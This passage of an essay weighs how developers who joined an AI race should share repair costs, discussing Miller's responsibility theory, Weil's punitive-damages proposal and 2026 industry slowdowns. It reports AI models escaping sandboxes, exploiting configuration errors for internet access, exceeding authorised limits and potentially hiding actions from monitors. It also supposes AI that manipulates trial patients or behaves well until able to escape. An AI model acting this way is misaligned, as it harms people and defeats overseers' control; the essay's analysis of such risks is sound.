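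Counting profit can greatly change how much each developer owes. Suppose developer D caused 50% of the added risk but made only 10% of the profit from the race, E caused 30% and made 30%, and F caused 20% and made 60%. If only added risk counts, D pays $5 billion of a $10 billion repair bill, E pays $3 billion and F pays $2 billion. If risk and profit count equally, D and E each pay $3 billion and F pays $4 billion.

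F has no obvious right to keep such large gains from a wrong it took part in. But it seems odd that D, which did the most damage, should pay less because its products sold badly. One could avoid this by charging each company for its share of the damage and also taking away its profit from the race. If those profits totaled $10 billion, D would owe $6 billion, E $6 billion and F $8 billion. F's profit would then increase what F owed without reducing what D owed. The total is more than the original bill, but there is probably enough useful safety work to spend it on.

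Only the extra profit from racing should count, since a company that developed AI more slowly would also have made money. Not all the money a developer receives is profit. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Most of that is investors' money, on which they expect a return. But it does increase what Anthropic can do, which Miller counts separately.

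Iwaki (2021) uses Miller's theory to argue that affluent people have a responsibility for poverty and environmental damage because they contribute to and benefit from the system that causes them. By the same argument, investors in AI companies, and perhaps some of the companies' customers, might share the duty to reduce the danger.

Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that because Miller's theory counts the ability to help, states that caused a problem and are to blame for it may escape responsibility for fixing it. A rich company that joined the race late might similarly end up paying for damage done by the company that started it. That would be unfair, but waiting for the company at fault to act could be dangerous. The rich company could start the work and recover the cost later, if a court or regulator could make the other company pay.

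It is also unclear what D owes if E and F refuse to do anything. In *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011), Miller argues that justice doesn't require people who have done their fair share to do other people's shares. That may be right about a charity appeal, but it is less convincing for a company that encouraged the others to race, because it helped cause their refusal.

### Paying before the catastrophe

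Courts usually make companies pay after someone has been hurt, which would be too late for many victims of a catastrophe. Even if the survivors could sue, the developer could lose no more than it owned. Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and runs a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $1 trillion, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 billion.

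In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. He reasons that a dangerous AI system may cause a smaller accident first. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might trick or threaten patients into taking part, and some might fall ill. A court can order the company to compensate those patients. But if the same fault could have led to something far worse, Weil thinks the court should also impose punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for any company to pay for or insure.

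In a simple version of the calculation,

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a smaller accident that a court can deal with.

Suppose releasing a model has a one in a million chance of killing 800 million people. That is 800 expected deaths, or $8 billion of expected harm if a court values each life at $10 million. If the release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, the company should owe $80 billion in damages if that accident happens. Before the release, the company would then face $8 billion in expected damages, which would give it good reason to make the model safer. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that those with little money could not ignore the threat of damages.

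American law makes this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said they should seldom be ten or more times the compensation. Such damages also may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. Weil recognises that judges or legislators would have to change some of the rules.

There are practical objections too. Juries would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. Companies would have more reason to hide small accidents. And the most worrying AI systems might not cause small accidents at all, for example if they behaved well until they were powerful enough to escape. Courts would then have no case in which to charge companies for the risk.

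The greatest difficulty in D's case is that so much of its contribution comes through its rivals. If F hurries because of D and then injures someone, the victim will find it much easier to sue F than D. Weil's damages would help by discouraging F from cutting its tests, but they would not charge D for the pressure it created.

The size of D's contribution is another problem. Two percentage points came to 16 million expected deaths, or $160 trillion at $10 million per death, which is more than the world produces in a year. No company could pay that or get insurance for it, so charging the full amount has the same effect as a ban.

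Amodei supports a milder form of liability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Under this standard, a careful company would owe nothing for the danger its models still posed, whereas Weil would charge it for that danger too. Amodei thinks liability can't ensure safety without regulation, and thezvi agrees.

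### The steps of 2026

Several developers held back in 2026 or called for the industry to do so. Some of these steps reduced a developer's contribution to the race, while others only added safety work or pressured governments.

| Step | Does it reduce the race contribution? | What it adds to the remedial duty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Yes, while they lasted | A temporary stop |
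| OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly | Rivals have one release fewer to match |
| Anthropic delaying its next training run | Yes, unless it makes up the time | A temporary stop |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Slightly | A small measure against repetition |
| Moving staff from capability research to safety | Yes | Repair as well as slowing down |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Not directly | A way to check promises |
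| The *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Amodei's essays | Not by themselves | Pressure for common limits |

OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted training on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days at most.

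OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the September pause as a real competitive sacrifice. It plausibly was, but OpenAI was mainly repairing its own defences. Pausing to do that was proper, but it was not an agreement to stop racing other developers.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra went further in one respect. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Rivals don't have to match an unreleased product, but the company that built it can still use it for research. Elon Musk said that month that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If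 the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, withholding such AI from customers does little to reduce it.

Anthropic's six-week delay affects training itself, so it is closer to stopping. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is much shorter than the slowdown that safety might require. In Gan's model, a common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, and six weeks is less than 3% of that increase. UA.News adds that Anthropic has continued smaller experiments, which will make up some of the lost time.

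UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have also moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring. This does more to offset a contribution to the race like D's than hiring the same number of new safety researchers would, because it also takes people off capabilities work.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants American law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of that research about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait about two thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait almost all the time. Research would slow by less than these fractions because the company could keep using its older models.

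Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But thezvi argues that the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect intellectual property.

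Evaluators can do useful work without slowing anything down. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evaluators could also check whether rivals were keeping an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such agreements are fragile when companies can secretly get ahead.

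The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could not slow their companies just by signing it, and Amodei's essays don't slow Anthropic unless it acts on them. But the signatures and essays do contribute to the acknowledgement that a wrongdoer would owe. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports the strategy as a whole. Since he doesn't think joining the race was wrong, he has no reason to apologise for it. D does have a reason to apologise, so it would have to say more plainly what it did and whom it endangered.

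### What if D stops alone?

D might object that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a more reckless company. Amodei has a similar worry about countries. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Events since October give the objection some support. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google apparently did not take its rivals' caution as a reason to wait. But it may have planned those releases long before, so they don't show that its rivals' restraint gave it the lead.

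The law on state responsibility allows a similar excuse. A state can sometimes break an obligation if that is the only way to avert a grave danger, but not if it contributed to the emergency. D helped create the race, so under a similar rule it could not use the race as an excuse. Even a state with a valid excuse must resume its obligation once the danger has passed, and may still owe compensation.

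That rule stops wrongdoers from profiting from emergencies they created, but applying it strictly to D could hurt other people. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 12% to 13% if D left and a reckless company took its place. D's past conduct would be hard to defend to the people in greater danger as a reason for making it leave. If D has strong evidence for those figures, it should probably stay for now. It would still owe those people an effort to slow down as much as it could without giving up its influence, and it should not keep the extra profit from staying.

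D can also press for limits that apply to its rivals. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four ways for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance on when they would pause. They could hire the same auditor and all pause if any company's model failed its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause. The legal version is the most useful to D because a careless rival could not simply refuse to take part.

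*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman has discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. Since antitrust law may discourage such agreements, Felstead suggests legal protection for genuine safety cooperation. But antitrust law generally lets companies ask the government for regulation, even jointly, so D can campaign for a binding limit now.

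Amodei's call for an AI slowdown may not succeed soon. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and that China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who want to go further than Amodei, have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

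Critics suspect that companies ask for regulation to protect themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's rules would let the leading companies shut out newcomers. D could make its campaign more credible by supporting rules that would end its own lead, and by telling legislators in advance exactly what limit it would accept. If D is right that its rivals would never accept the same limit voluntarily, it loses nothing in the meantime by publicly promising to stop as soon as the law stops them too.
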